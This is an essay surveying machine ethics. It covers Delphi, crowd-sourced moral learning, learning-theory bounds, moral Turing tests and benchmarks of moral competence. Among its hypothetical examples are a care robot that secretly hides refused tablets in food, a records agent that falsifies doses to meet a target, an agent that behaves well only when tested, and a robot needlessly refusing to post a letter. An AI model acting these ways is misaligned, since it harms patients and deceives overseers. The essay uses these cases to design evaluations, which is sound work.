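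They also doubted whether average behaviour is good enough, and asked whether a robot facing a burglar would do what most people do, "get scared and do nothing". They admitted that the majority may not always be right, but thought common mistakes, such as being wrong about the exact height of Mount Everest, were harmless. Moral mistakes, however, can harm the people the majority is mistaken about.

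Copying what people do is also different from copying what they approve of. If most visitors to a ward talked too loudly but agreed that visitors should be quiet, a robot would behave better if it learned from their judgements rather than their conduct. In a later paper, *Experience of Crowds as a Guarantee for Safe Artificial Self* (2014), Rzepka and Araki relied on people's judgements of others. Their program accepted a verdict only if more than two-thirds of the people it found agreed, and it matched the answers of human subjects in 77.8 per cent of cases. The threshold prevents a machine from taking sides when opinion is closely divided, but not from adopting a prejudice that nine in ten people share.

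### What language models change

Large language models also learn from millions of people. Developers first train a network to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. In the process, the network learns a great deal about what people praise, condemn and excuse, including views that contradict each other. Further training affects which of these views appear in its answers.

In one common method, people compare pairs of answers from a language model, and a second network learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the second network scores highly. In another method, developers write down principles, and a model judges which answers comply with them.

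A language model can learn from descriptions in ordinary words, without anyone first stating a moral principle. Much early work in machine ethics assumed instead that somebody must identify the relevant duties before a machine can learn anything. The Andersons, for example, had to choose three duties and a scale before MedEthEx could learn from its four cases.

Even when a system learns moral judgement from human data, someone has to choose the text, the raters and the objective. Patients and nurses might rate the same response to a patient's refusal differently, and both groups might give different ratings if the developers asked which response was kinder instead of more useful.

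The objective also determines how disagreement among raters affects the model's answers. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer an answer that urges the patient to take her tablet, and 40 prefer one that accepts her refusal. In a widely used method, the predicted chance that raters prefer the first answer is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is its score minus the other answer's score. To predict 60 per cent, the second network must make d equal to ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A language model that simply maximised the score would urge the patient every time, and its answers would not reflect the view of the 40. Developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, which reduces this effect.

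### Why every learner needs a bias

In the 1990s, David Wolpert and others proved the No Free Lunch theorems, which concern the limits of learning from examples. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) explains them using bowls of oatmeal that are hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not. The example also works with patients refusing medicine. Suppose each refusal has three yes-or-no features: whether the patient is confused, whether missing the dose is dangerous, and whether her family agrees with her. There are then eight kinds of refusal. If experts judge six of them and say "accept" each time, the right answers for the other two could still be any of four combinations.

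| Right answers for the two remaining kinds | Mistakes by a learner that predicts "accept" twice | Mistakes by a learner that predicts "challenge" twice |
|---|---|---|
| Accept, accept | 0 | 2 |
| Accept, challenge | 1 | 1 |
| Challenge, accept | 1 | 1 |
| Challenge, challenge | 2 | 0 |

Every learner makes one mistake on average, so continuing the experts' pattern seems no better than reversing it.

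This average treats the four combinations as equally likely. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that nobody has justified this assumption. They add that it amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because it makes the six known verdicts irrelevant to the other two. Hardly anyone thinks moral verdicts are unrelated in this way. Even a particularist would normally expect two very similar refusals to deserve the same response.

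The theorems do show that no learner does well on every possible problem. A learner needs an inductive bias, a set of assumptions that lets it generalise from the examples it has seen to new ones. In ethics, these include assumptions about which cases are alike. A program that groups refusals by how confused the patient is will generalise differently from one that groups them by what her family thinks, and choosing between the two is partly a moral decision.

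Testing a learning algorithm on cases held back from training doesn't remove the need for assumptions. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) describes two scientists who choose from the same set of favourite algorithms. One picks the algorithm that does best on the held-back cases, and the other picks the one that does worst. Without an assumption about the world, the theorems give no reason to prefer either scientist's hypothesis.

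Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a "model", here meaning a set of candidate hypotheses that expresses the user's assumptions. Mathematicians can then prove that a method does well relative to that set. In this sense, choosing the rule that makes the fewest mistakes is better than choosing the one that makes the most. A hospital could therefore have a proof that its program will probably find nearly the best of the rules that weigh harm, benefit and autonomy, though the proof would not show that any of those rules is good.

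### How many examples are enough?

Suppose H is a finite set of |H| candidate rules, one of which is right. The learner keeps any rule that agrees with all its examples. It should end up with a rule that is wrong in at most a fraction ε of cases, with at most a δ chance of failure. The number of examples it needs follows in three steps.

1. A rule that is wrong in more than a fraction ε of cases agrees with n random examples with a probability below (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn).
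2. There are at most |H| such rules, so the chance that any of them agrees with every example is at most |H| × e^(−εn).
3. Setting this equal to δ gives n = (1/ε) ln(|H|/δ).

With 2^20 rules (about a million) and error and failure rates of 5 per cent each, n = 20 × ln(2^20/0.05), or about 337.2, so 338 examples suffice. Lowering the error rate alone to 1 per cent raises this number to 1,686. Doubling the number of rules adds only about 14 examples at the 5 per cent error rate.

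This is encouraging, but the number of examples needed depends on how many rules the designers have already ruled out. If they allow every way of filling in the Andersons' table of 18 kinds of refusal, there are 2^18 rules, and the formula gives 310 examples for a table with only 18 rows. Without an assumption connecting the rows, the learner has to see nearly all of them. MedEthEx needed only four examples because its designers allowed only certain kinds of rule and it preferred some of these to others.

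For large neural networks, the formula gives far more training examples than necessary. A network with 11 billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, has up to 2^(176 billion) possible settings. At error and failure rates of 5 per cent, the formula gives about 2.4 trillion examples, yet networks of this size often generalise well from far fewer. Stenseke notes that researchers can't rigorously explain why. The formula gives a sufficient number of examples, but a learner may need many fewer.

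### Do its assumptions hold for ethics?

The formula assumes that none of the examples are labelled wrongly. If just 1 per cent of the labels were wrong at random, the right rule would have only about a 3 per cent chance of agreeing with all 338 examples, so the learner would probably reject it. The learner should instead choose the rule with the fewest mistakes, but this takes more data. A standard bound is (2/ε²) ln(2|H|/δ), which gives 14,042 examples for the same million rules and 5 per cent rates. The guarantee is also weaker, since it says only that the chosen rule is at most five percentage points worse than the best one in the set.

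Noise can also make the search for a rule harder. Stenseke gives the example of rules that weigh several features and compare the total with a threshold. If one of these rules fits all the examples, an algorithm can find it in polynomial time, but if none does, finding the best one is NP-hard.

More examples can cancel out random slips, such as a tired rater pressing the wrong button, but not an error that the raters share. If every rater thinks that elderly patients should not refuse treatment, the program will learn that view more accurately with more examples.

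The formula also assumes that the right rule is in the set. Designers cannot check this without already knowing the right rule. If that rule depends on something they left out, such as the patient's privacy, no amount of data will produce it. Language models have an advantage because a description in words can mention anything, but the rater still has to mention the right details and the model has to treat them as important.

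The remaining assumption is that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. A hospital could roughly satisfy this by training a robot on refusals from its own wards and using it only there, but a chatbot that answers anyone about anything cannot. Even in the hospital, the guarantee covers only the overall rate of mistakes. If one patient in a hundred has a particular allergy, a rule could be wrong about every one of them and still meet the 1 per cent standard.

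None of these assumptions is safe for ethics in general, although careful designers can come closer to meeting them in a narrow domain. Stenseke concludes that the main problem for moral machine learning is justifying its moral assumptions, more than the computation it requires. He also doubts that such systems can produce new moral insight, since their designers must already have a fairly clear idea of what counts as good performance.

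His conclusion about justification is right, and it applies even when a bias looks purely technical. MedEthEx's preference for rules that restrict few duties determined whether a doctor should challenge a confused patient who faced some harm, although the preference sounds morally neutral. His doubt about insight is less convincing. A hospital might learn from a program trained on thousands of verdicts that its staff challenge refusals more often when the patient is poor. Even if nobody had known this beforehand, the staff could recognise it as a fault by standards they already held.

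### The Delphi experiment

Delphi, a system from the Allen Institute for AI, learns from the crowd on a large scale. It takes a short description of an act and returns a moral judgement. According to *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), its training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, contains 1.7 million judgements from earlier collections, in which crowdworkers (people who do short online tasks for pay) had judged everyday situations. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 1.5 million of them come from a collection called Social Chemistry. The researchers started with a language model with 11 billion parameters that had already been trained to answer common-sense questions, then trained it on this data.

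Delphi's answers matched crowdworkers' judgements 92.8 per cent of the time on examples it had not seen. Its answers also changed with context. It judged killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. When trained on only 0.1 per cent of the training examples, or roughly 1,700, it still matched the crowdworkers 86.9 per cent of the time. Much of its ability must therefore have come from its earlier training on text, which gave it an inductive bias that nobody had written down.

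The public soon found less impressive answers. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi approved of spending $15, $15,000 or $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children, but objected to $15 billion. Visitors could easily get it to make racist, sexist or pro-genocide statements. Within days the website carried a disclaimer, and users later had to tick three boxes before asking a question.

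To look for bias systematically, the researchers then combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 descriptions of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3 per cent of them, and did worst on statements about people of low social or economic status. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the figure fell to 0.2 per cent. Part of the problem may therefore be that the original wording can also describe what happens in practice, and poor people often lack these rights in practice.

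Delphi also classed eating with the left hand in India as normal, though many people there find it offensive. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi's data comes mainly from educated white Americans. Its accuracy of 92.8 per cent therefore measures agreement with that group, and a system could score 100 per cent by reproducing all of the group's prejudices.

### Is a moral average a moral judgement?

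Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, object to the whole task of predicting moral judgements from text, and consider any system for it "unsafe at any accuracy". Some of their complaints are about the data, and better data could fix at least some of these. Many of the situations came from Reddit, especially a forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Some of the judgements are about what is unwise rather than unethical, such as drinking soy milk with a soy allergy. The descriptions also omit most of the context.

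Their more fundamental complaint is about averaging moral judgements. At a well-known contest, the mean guess of an ox's weight was very close to the truth. Talat and colleagues think it is a category mistake to treat morality in the same way, because no fact is available to check the average against. Many Europeans are prejudiced against Roma people, and a model trained on their judgements could reproduce this prejudice.

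Even if there are moral facts that nobody can measure, as a moral realist could argue, averaging people's judgements would not be a reliable way to find them. Averaging the guesses about the ox worked because the high guesses offset the low ones, but nothing offsets a prejudice that most people share. A crowd's agreement is therefore better evidence about harmless everyday questions, such as whether to thank a host, than about groups the crowd dislikes.

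Talat and colleagues also reject the claim that Delphi only describes people's opinions. A reply such as "it's wrong" is guidance on how to judge the act, whatever the system's makers intended. They have a point, but designers could largely fix this by changing the output to a description, such as "About 80 per cent of the American crowdworkers we asked would call this rude", and letting the user decide what to make of it. This would not work for a robot that has to act on its judgements, because it must turn the percentage into a decision.

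Their final worry is that nobody can argue with a verdict that comes from thousands of anonymous crowdworkers, none of whom is accountable for it. Societies have changed their moral views, for example about slavery, partly because people could argue against the majority. This is a serious objection to hiding such a system inside a machine that makes decisions about people. The objection is weaker when the system only advises a nurse, provided she has the time and confidence to contradict it.

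Talat and colleagues would rather make technology safe in the way that seat belts are, with no moral reasoning built in. This is not always enough, because a robot could feed a patient safely and still be acting against her decision to stop eating.

### The researchers' later account

In 2025, Jiang and colleagues connected Delphi with John Rawls's 1951 proposal that philosophers could discover common moral patterns by collecting people's judgements of many cases. Jiang and colleagues argue that learning from examples handles complicated situations better than applying a few abstract rules, and that it relies less on researchers' own values.

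The comparison makes the data seem better than they are, because Rawls wanted the considered judgements of competent people, not quick reactions to a line of text. Rawls later adopted reflective equilibrium, in which principles can also correct judgements. Jiang and colleagues agree that principles should correct Delphi's judgements, and they tried two ways of doing this.

The first was to collect corrected answers to 78,131 questions from the public website, many of them about race, gender and other identities. After further training on these answers, the system rejected 0.7 per cent of the human rights statements, down from 1.3 per cent.

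The second combined Delphi with ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". Given a description like "mass genocide for the greater good", the program splits the act into parts, rewords it, and collects verdicts on all the versions from both Delphi and the rules. It then checks the verdicts for logical conflicts and discards those that fit worst with the rest. In this example, it discards Delphi's favourable verdict on achieving a greater good and classifies the act as wrong. The method raised accuracy by 3.7 per cent on deliberately difficult questions but lowered it by 2 per cent on ordinary ones.

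Both repairs needed a standard that did not come from the original crowd. The researchers could call the rejected statements errors only because they had assumed that everyone should have every right in the Declaration, which is an excellent assumption but a moral one. Learning from examples therefore reduces the number of moral principles that designers must state, but they must still state some. Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi is not ready to guide anyone's everyday ethical decisions.

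### Do written values make a model an explicit ethical agent?

Developers of commercial language models also combine examples with stated values. Anthropic publishes what it calls a constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution mostly explains values and the reasons for them, and leaves the model to judge how to apply them, apart from a short list of things the model must never do. OpenAI has described a method called deliberative alignment, which trains a model to recall the relevant parts of OpenAI's written policies and reason from them before answering.

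An explicit ethical agent in Moor's sense has to use principles itself, whereas a written document may guide only the training. Suppose developers use the principle "respect a competent patient's refusal" to grade a robot's answers, and the robot learns to give answers that get good grades. The developers have applied the principle, but the robot may have learned either the principle or only habits that usually agree with it, as Guarini's network may have done.

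A model that recalls the principle, works out that it covers the patient in front of it and acts accordingly is much closer to Moor's description. The recalled text must also affect what the model does, since otherwise its reasoning would be an explanation made up after the fact. Current models probably fall between implicit and explicit agents, and the same model may be nearer to one or the other depending on the question. Moor allowed for differences of degree, but they make it harder to attach legal consequences to his categories. Czyszczoń (2025) examines this legal use of the categories in connection with the European Union's AI Act.

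A document that relies on judgement also provides less of what the Andersons wanted from explicit principles. "Care about the patient's well-being and respect her choices" does not specify which matters more in a given case, so the model's verdict will depend partly on the inductive bias it got from its training. People who read the document therefore cannot predict the verdict from it.

Whether a written principle guides a particular robot is partly an empirical question. Suppose a hospital adds an instruction that the robot must call a nurse after a second refusal. The instruction is guiding the robot if it immediately starts calling a nurse in situations where it did not before, but it is guiding the engineers if the robot's behaviour changes only after they retrain it.

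## How anyone could tell that a machine judges well

Researchers in machine ethics can show progress only if a later system does better than an earlier one by a measure that the builders of both accept. But anyone who proposes a measure of moral judgement has already taken a position on what good judgement is. If two teams each build a care robot and claim that theirs responds better when someone refuses medicine, no experiment can settle the argument unless the teams agree on what responding well means.

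In a 2020 survey, Tolmeijer and colleagues examined how the builders of 48 ethical machines had evaluated them. More than half had done no evaluation or only an informal one, such as describing a few example scenarios or remarking that the results looked reasonable. The rest were split about equally between testing their machines and offering some kind of formal proof. The survey lists MedEthEx as tested against expert opinion, although the team's own ethicist had helped decide the right answers. For EthEl, the Andersons' later program for reminding patients, it lists only example scenarios.

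Tolmeijer and colleagues found no benchmarks (standard tasks for comparing systems), few data sets and very little published code. They called machine ethics a fragmented field, in which separate groups of researchers confirmed each other's assumptions and rarely communicated with other groups. A group that translated ethical theories into logic could check whether its translation was faithful, while a group that trained neural networks could count how often the networks agreed with people. Neither group could use its results to show that its systems were better than the other's.

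A tester could take the right answers from public opinion, experts or the law, but each source has problems. Public opinion differs between cultures, and even a wide consensus can be wrong. Experts disagree about fundamental questions, and some philosophers doubt that moral expertise exists. The law is more definite but does not cover most of daily life, so a robot that constantly lied to its user might break no law.

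Tolmeijer and colleagues think these difficulties matter less in practice than in theory, because people mostly agree about everyday situations, which rarely involve dilemmas. They recommend benchmarks for particular domains, built from typical cases and answers that domain experts accept. Such benchmarks would work for many cases in which a patient refuses medicine, but they would show much less about how a robot handles the cases on which nurses disagree.

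In 2024, Stenseke still found no benchmark for machine ethics, either general or for a single domain, and concluded that results applied only to the conditions of each experiment. His description fits purpose-built ethical machines better than language models, for which researchers had already published several ethics benchmarks. A general benchmark would also have to compare machines that take different inputs. MedEthEx takes scores and a language model takes words, so to give both the same case, a tester would have to turn the description into scores, which itself requires moral judgement.

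### The moral Turing test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed testing a machine's intelligence by having a judge exchange typed messages with the machine and a person, and try to tell which was which. In 2000 Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser considered a version in which the conversation is about morality. The machine passes if judges cannot pick it out more often than they would by guessing. The test is attractive because people can run it without first agreeing on a moral theory.

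If a judge has to tell a machine from a person, the machine could fail by being too good. If it never lost patience or made excuses, the judge might identify it immediately. Allen, Varner and Zinser therefore suggested a comparative test, in which the judge decides whether the machine or the person is more moral. The machine passes if it does at least as well as the person.

Passing the comparative test is not always reassuring. Suppose judges compare a robot with a nurse in ten situations and prefer the robot's behaviour in nine of them. In the tenth, the robot holds a patient down and forces a tablet into her mouth. If the judges just count situations, the robot easily passes. The result also depends on the nurse, since a robot could look good next to a careless one.

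Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz argued in 2016 that moral Turing tests are flawed because they rely on imitation. A machine could pass by deceiving the judges, or by reasoning badly without the judges noticing. Arnold and Scheutz wanted verification instead, in which designers build transparent and accountable reasoning processes that reliably indicate how the system will behave.

A machine can answer moral questions well and still act badly. A care robot might talk thoughtfully about respecting refusals, but at night crush the refused tablets into patients' food. It could pass both tests if the judges only read its answers. Allen and his co-authors also described a version in which judges compare accounts of what a person and a machine have done, with any clues to their identity removed. That version would expose the robot only if someone had found out about the food.

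Verification would expose it if engineers could trace what controls the robot's arm. They would have to check that the reasoning behind its answers also selects its actions, because one component might produce the speech and another the movements. In a program like MedEthEx, engineers can read the principle that selects the action. Large neural networks are much harder to check. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) notes that researchers can trace some causal links inside smaller models, but not well enough to confirm that a verdict rests on the morally important considerations.

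Dyrkolbotn and colleagues propose a way to verify a machine without reading its internal logic. Observers keep revising their theory of the machine's behaviour as they see more of it, much as people do with each other. For machines that make their own ethical decisions, the guarantee would be that the machine always takes certain considerations into account, rather than that certain behaviour never occurs. A hospital could partly check this by changing one fact at a time. If the robot treats a confused patient exactly like one who understands the risk, it is probably not considering whether patients understand. The observers would still have to watch the robot at night, since a theory based only on its conversation would predict that it never tampers with food.

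### Do people prefer the machine's answers?

In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues ran simplified versions of both tests with GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023. Each of the 286 American adults in the final sample read ten pairs of short passages explaining why an act was or was not wrong. Five of the acts were moral offences, such as an armed robbery, and five broke social conventions, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. GPT-4 wrote one passage in each pair and a philosophy undergraduate wrote the other.

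Participants first compared the passages without being told that a computer had written any of them, and only seven guessed that one had. The researchers scored each quality from −10, for a participant who preferred GPT-4 in every pair, to +10, for one who always preferred the student. Someone who preferred GPT-4 in five pairs and the student in three, with no preference in the other two, would score −2. The average was about −3.0 for intelligence, −2.1 for agreement and −1.2 for virtue. There was no significant difference in compassion or bias.

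The researchers then revealed that a computer had written one passage in each pair and asked participants to identify it. The typical participant was right about seven pairs out of ten. GPT-4 therefore failed the ordinary moral Turing test but passed the comparative one, which was meant for this situation.

The researchers chose the best student passages from a class of 68 but used GPT-4's first answers, so the selection did not favour the model. But the students were writing a few sentences for a survey, and GPT-4's passages were longer, averaging 405 characters against the students' 324. About 70 per cent of participants mentioned length as a difference, and the same proportion mentioned word choice. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the model's apparent superiority to its style.

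Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, showed 153 people answers to moral and non-moral dilemmas from 30 humans and two versions of GPT-3.5, an old model by the time the paper appeared. Participants identified the source more often than chance but less than 75 per cent of the time. They were less likely to agree with an answer if they believed that an AI had written it, whether or not one had. Typing errors, length and the use of "I" also affected their judgements. In particularly hard moral cases, however, they tended to favour the machine's justifications.

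A professional ethicist is a more demanding comparison than an undergraduate. Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher at New York University, answers readers' moral problems in The Ethicist, a New York Times column. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared his advice with that of GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found GPT-4o's slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance.

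Most of those raters were not experts, but an earlier study included some who were. According to its abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *GPT as ethical advisor* (2024), people recruited online, business students, and a panel of academics and clergy rated advice from Appiah and GPT-4. The ratings showed no significant difference in perceived value. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (2026) describes a pilot with twenty dilemmas from the column, in which researchers gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example so that differences in style would be less likely to determine the ratings.

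### Was the preferred answer right?

These experiments measured what people thought of moral answers. Dillion and colleagues accurately call the expertise "perceived" in their title, because a rating of "more correct" is an opinion. In the armed robbery case, both the student and GPT-4 said that the robber had acted wrongly, so participants were choosing between two explanations of the same verdict. We can learn little about how well someone judges from their explanation of why robbery is wrong.

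With harder cases, raters may miss what is wrong with an answer. Suppose a daughter asks whether to tell her mother about a serious diagnosis, and mentions near the end of a long letter that her mother once asked to always be told the truth. One adviser writes a warm, balanced reply about protecting people from distress and never mentions the request. Another writes two blunt sentences about the request. Readers who skimmed the letter might well prefer the first reply, although it leaves out the most important fact.

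Researchers can test for this kind of mistake without settling which moral theory is true. They could write letters that each contain one decisive fact, have several people with different moral views confirm that a good answer must address it, and count how often each adviser does. The count would measure only part of good judgement, because an adviser could address the fact badly, but it would be harder to raise by writing well.

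The distinction matters because people may act on the advice. Aharoni and colleagues worry that people who think a model's moral reasoning is better than a human's will uncritically accept harmful guidance from it. High ratings show that a model can persuade its users, which makes its good advice more useful but also makes its mistakes more dangerous.

### Competence and performance

A robot can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, a 2026 paper in *Nature* by Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and others, distinguishes moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A model may imitate moral reasoning without actually doing it, which the paper calls the facsimile problem.

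Suppose two robots correctly decide whether to accept a patient's refusal in 100 test cases. One considers whether the patient understands the risk and how much harm could follow. The other has learned that "accept" is usually right when the word "refuses" appears in the description. If a confused patient then refuses to hand back tablets that belong to the woman in the next bed, the second robot lets the patient keep them, which could injure someone. The 100 test cases did not reveal this difference between the robots.

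Competence is therefore useful mainly as evidence about cases nobody has tested. Haas and colleagues recommend both confirmatory tests, designed to find signs that a model is competent, and adversarial tests, designed to show that it is not. The case of the borrowed tablets is adversarial because it resembles an ordinary refusal but calls for a different response.

In *Discerning What Matters* (2025), Kilov, Hendy and colleagues criticised earlier studies for using stories in which the morally important facts were already obvious, for scoring verdicts instead of reasoning, and for rarely checking whether a model can detect when it needs more information. They compared six language models with non-experts and professional philosophers, separately scoring parts of moral reasoning such as identifying the relevant facts, weighing them and recognising what was missing.

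The models generally did better than the non-experts on the usual kind of story, but several did significantly worse than people when Kilov and colleagues buried the relevant facts among irrelevant details. A robot on a ward would also have to pick out the relevant facts, since patients don't say which of their remarks are morally important. The result is from 2025, and later models may do better.

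A dispute about a newer benchmark shows how much results depend on the form of the question. *MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026) introduces the benchmark of the same name as a test of moral reasoning rather than outcomes. The benchmark scores answers against lists of considerations that a good answer should include. *How LLMs Reason About Morality (Not Like You)*, a newsletter article, reports average scores of 77.5 per cent for avoiding harmful recommendations but only 41.5 per cent for weighing competing considerations and justifying the trade-offs.

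*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) argues that such results make models look worse than they are, because an open-ended question does not bring out all the analysis a model can do. It reports that leading models, when asked to write the marking lists themselves, included 83 to 89 per cent of the considerations on the human lists. This is good evidence that the models can recognise what matters when asked to list it. A robot that considers a patient's loneliness only when asked for a list would still treat her badly, so both kinds of result matter in deciding whether to rely on it.

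### Changing the wording, the order and the language

A competent judge should not change her verdict because someone relabelled the options. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that language models' answers could change when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They concluded that biases in how earlier studies presented the options undermined those studies' findings about models' moral preferences.

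The order of the options can greatly affect a test score. Suppose a model always chooses the first of two options, and that option is right in 80 of 100 questions. The model scores 80 per cent without considering any of the questions. If the researchers ask every question twice, once with the options in each order, it scores 50 per cent. If they count an answer only when the model gets both versions right, it scores zero. Testing both orders with both kinds of label would require four versions of each question.

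Consistency is a fair requirement even for people who disagree about ethics. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, a 2023 study, treats giving the same advice on the same issue as a minimum condition for a reliable adviser. It also notes that people often fail to meet this condition, because irrelevant differences in wording affect human moral judgement too.

Consistency across languages and cultures is harder to interpret. Suppose a model recommends respecting a father's refusal of treatment when his daughter asks in English, but overriding it when a daughter in the same position asks in Japanese. The language may have affected the verdict for no good reason, or the model may have inferred that the families live in different places, with different laws and expectations about who decides. Testers can separate these explanations by presenting the same story in both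 languages, with the location and the family's wishes fully stated. If the verdicts still differ, the difference is probably an error.

Even then, they would have to decide whether a model's advice to families should vary by country when the facts are otherwise the same, and relativists and realists may disagree about that. A single percentage for "consistency across cultures" would hide this disagreement. Haas and colleagues count moral pluralism among the main challenges for testing models that people use worldwide.

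### Reasoning or rhetoric?

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), recommend judging models by the quality of their reasoning, the reasonableness of their conclusions and their consistency, rather than by the accuracy of their verdicts. Two models could then reach different conclusions about a disputed case and both do well, as two good nurses might.

But good reasons are easy to imitate. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), Kasat, Singh and colleagues collected more than 600 responses from 13 language models to six well-known dilemmas. They classified the responses by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment, through following social rules, to reasoning from general principles. Most adults reason at the middle stages. The models overwhelmingly used the language of the top two, regardless of their size, their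 design or the wording of the prompts.

Kasat and colleagues suspect that this reflects impressive moral language learned in training rather than moral maturity. The models sounded almost the same in every dilemma, and some gave reasons that did not match the action they chose. The researchers used other language models to classify the responses, which weakens their evidence, although they checked the method with three such models. Kohlberg's ranking is also disputable, since a nurse who says "the patient trusted me" is not obviously a worse reasoner than one who appeals to universal rights.

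One proposal for a better test is to write dilemmas in which the most impressive-sounding answer supports the wrong action. For example, a patient asks a robot to post a letter to her bank. A robot that relies on rhetoric might refuse after a long explanation of its duty to protect vulnerable people from financial harm. If nothing in the case suggests that the patient is confused or that anyone is exploiting her, the robot should post the letter.

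Some models also write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text does not always show what produced the answer. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* reports that earlier researchers gave models a hidden bias and found that they rationalised the biased answer without mentioning the bias. A tester can look for this by changing the fact that the model gives as its reason. If a robot says that it called the doctor because the patient was in pain, but also calls the doctor when the same patient is comfortable, pain was probably not the reason.

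### From stated values to conduct

People sometimes endorse a value and then judge particular cases in ways that conflict with it. In a 2024 study reviewed in MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, Nunes and colleagues measured how well the abstract values that models expressed predicted their judgements about concrete situations. For GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, the abstract values accounted for between 1 and 10 per cent of the variation in the concrete judgements, compared with between 17 and 38 per cent for people. Stated values therefore predicted judgements poorly in people and even more poorly in these models. Both models are now old, and the result may not apply to their successors.

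Judging a situation is different from acting in it, and a language-model agent may have a goal that competes with its stated values. Suppose an agent keeps the medicine records on a ward and is told to get the proportion of doses taken above 95 per cent. When asked directly, it answers that falsifying a record is wrong. The informative test is whether it records a refused dose as "taken" when the proportion is 94 per cent and nobody has mentioned honesty.

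*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) claims in its subtitle that agents of this kind lack the prerequisites for coherent alignment. It proposes measuring an agent's competence by structural conditions, rather than by comparison with people, before choosing the agent's values. One such condition might be that an agent that puts honesty above meeting targets on Monday still does so on Tuesday unless something relevant has changed. Researchers who disagree about ethics could all use such a measure, although consistency alone would not show that an agent was good.

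Tests of conduct have to be large, because serious misconduct may be rare. If the agent falsifies one record in a hundred, a test with 100 opportunities has about a 37 per cent chance (0.99^100) of missing it. If the agent falsifies nothing in 300 independent trials, the hospital can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 1 per cent. A rate just under 1 per cent may still be too high, because a hospital chain that handles 10,000 refused doses a day would end up with almost 100 false records daily.

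The calculation also holds only if the trials resemble ordinary work. An agent that could recognise a test might behave well only during the test, as a nurse might during an inspection. The hospital can reduce this risk by comparing a random sample of the agent's real records with what patients and nurses report. This would catch a false entry whatever the agent had said about honesty, but it would work only for misconduct that leaves something to check. For example, the hospital can't check for a tactless remark to a frightened patient unless someone else was in the room or the patient mentions it.
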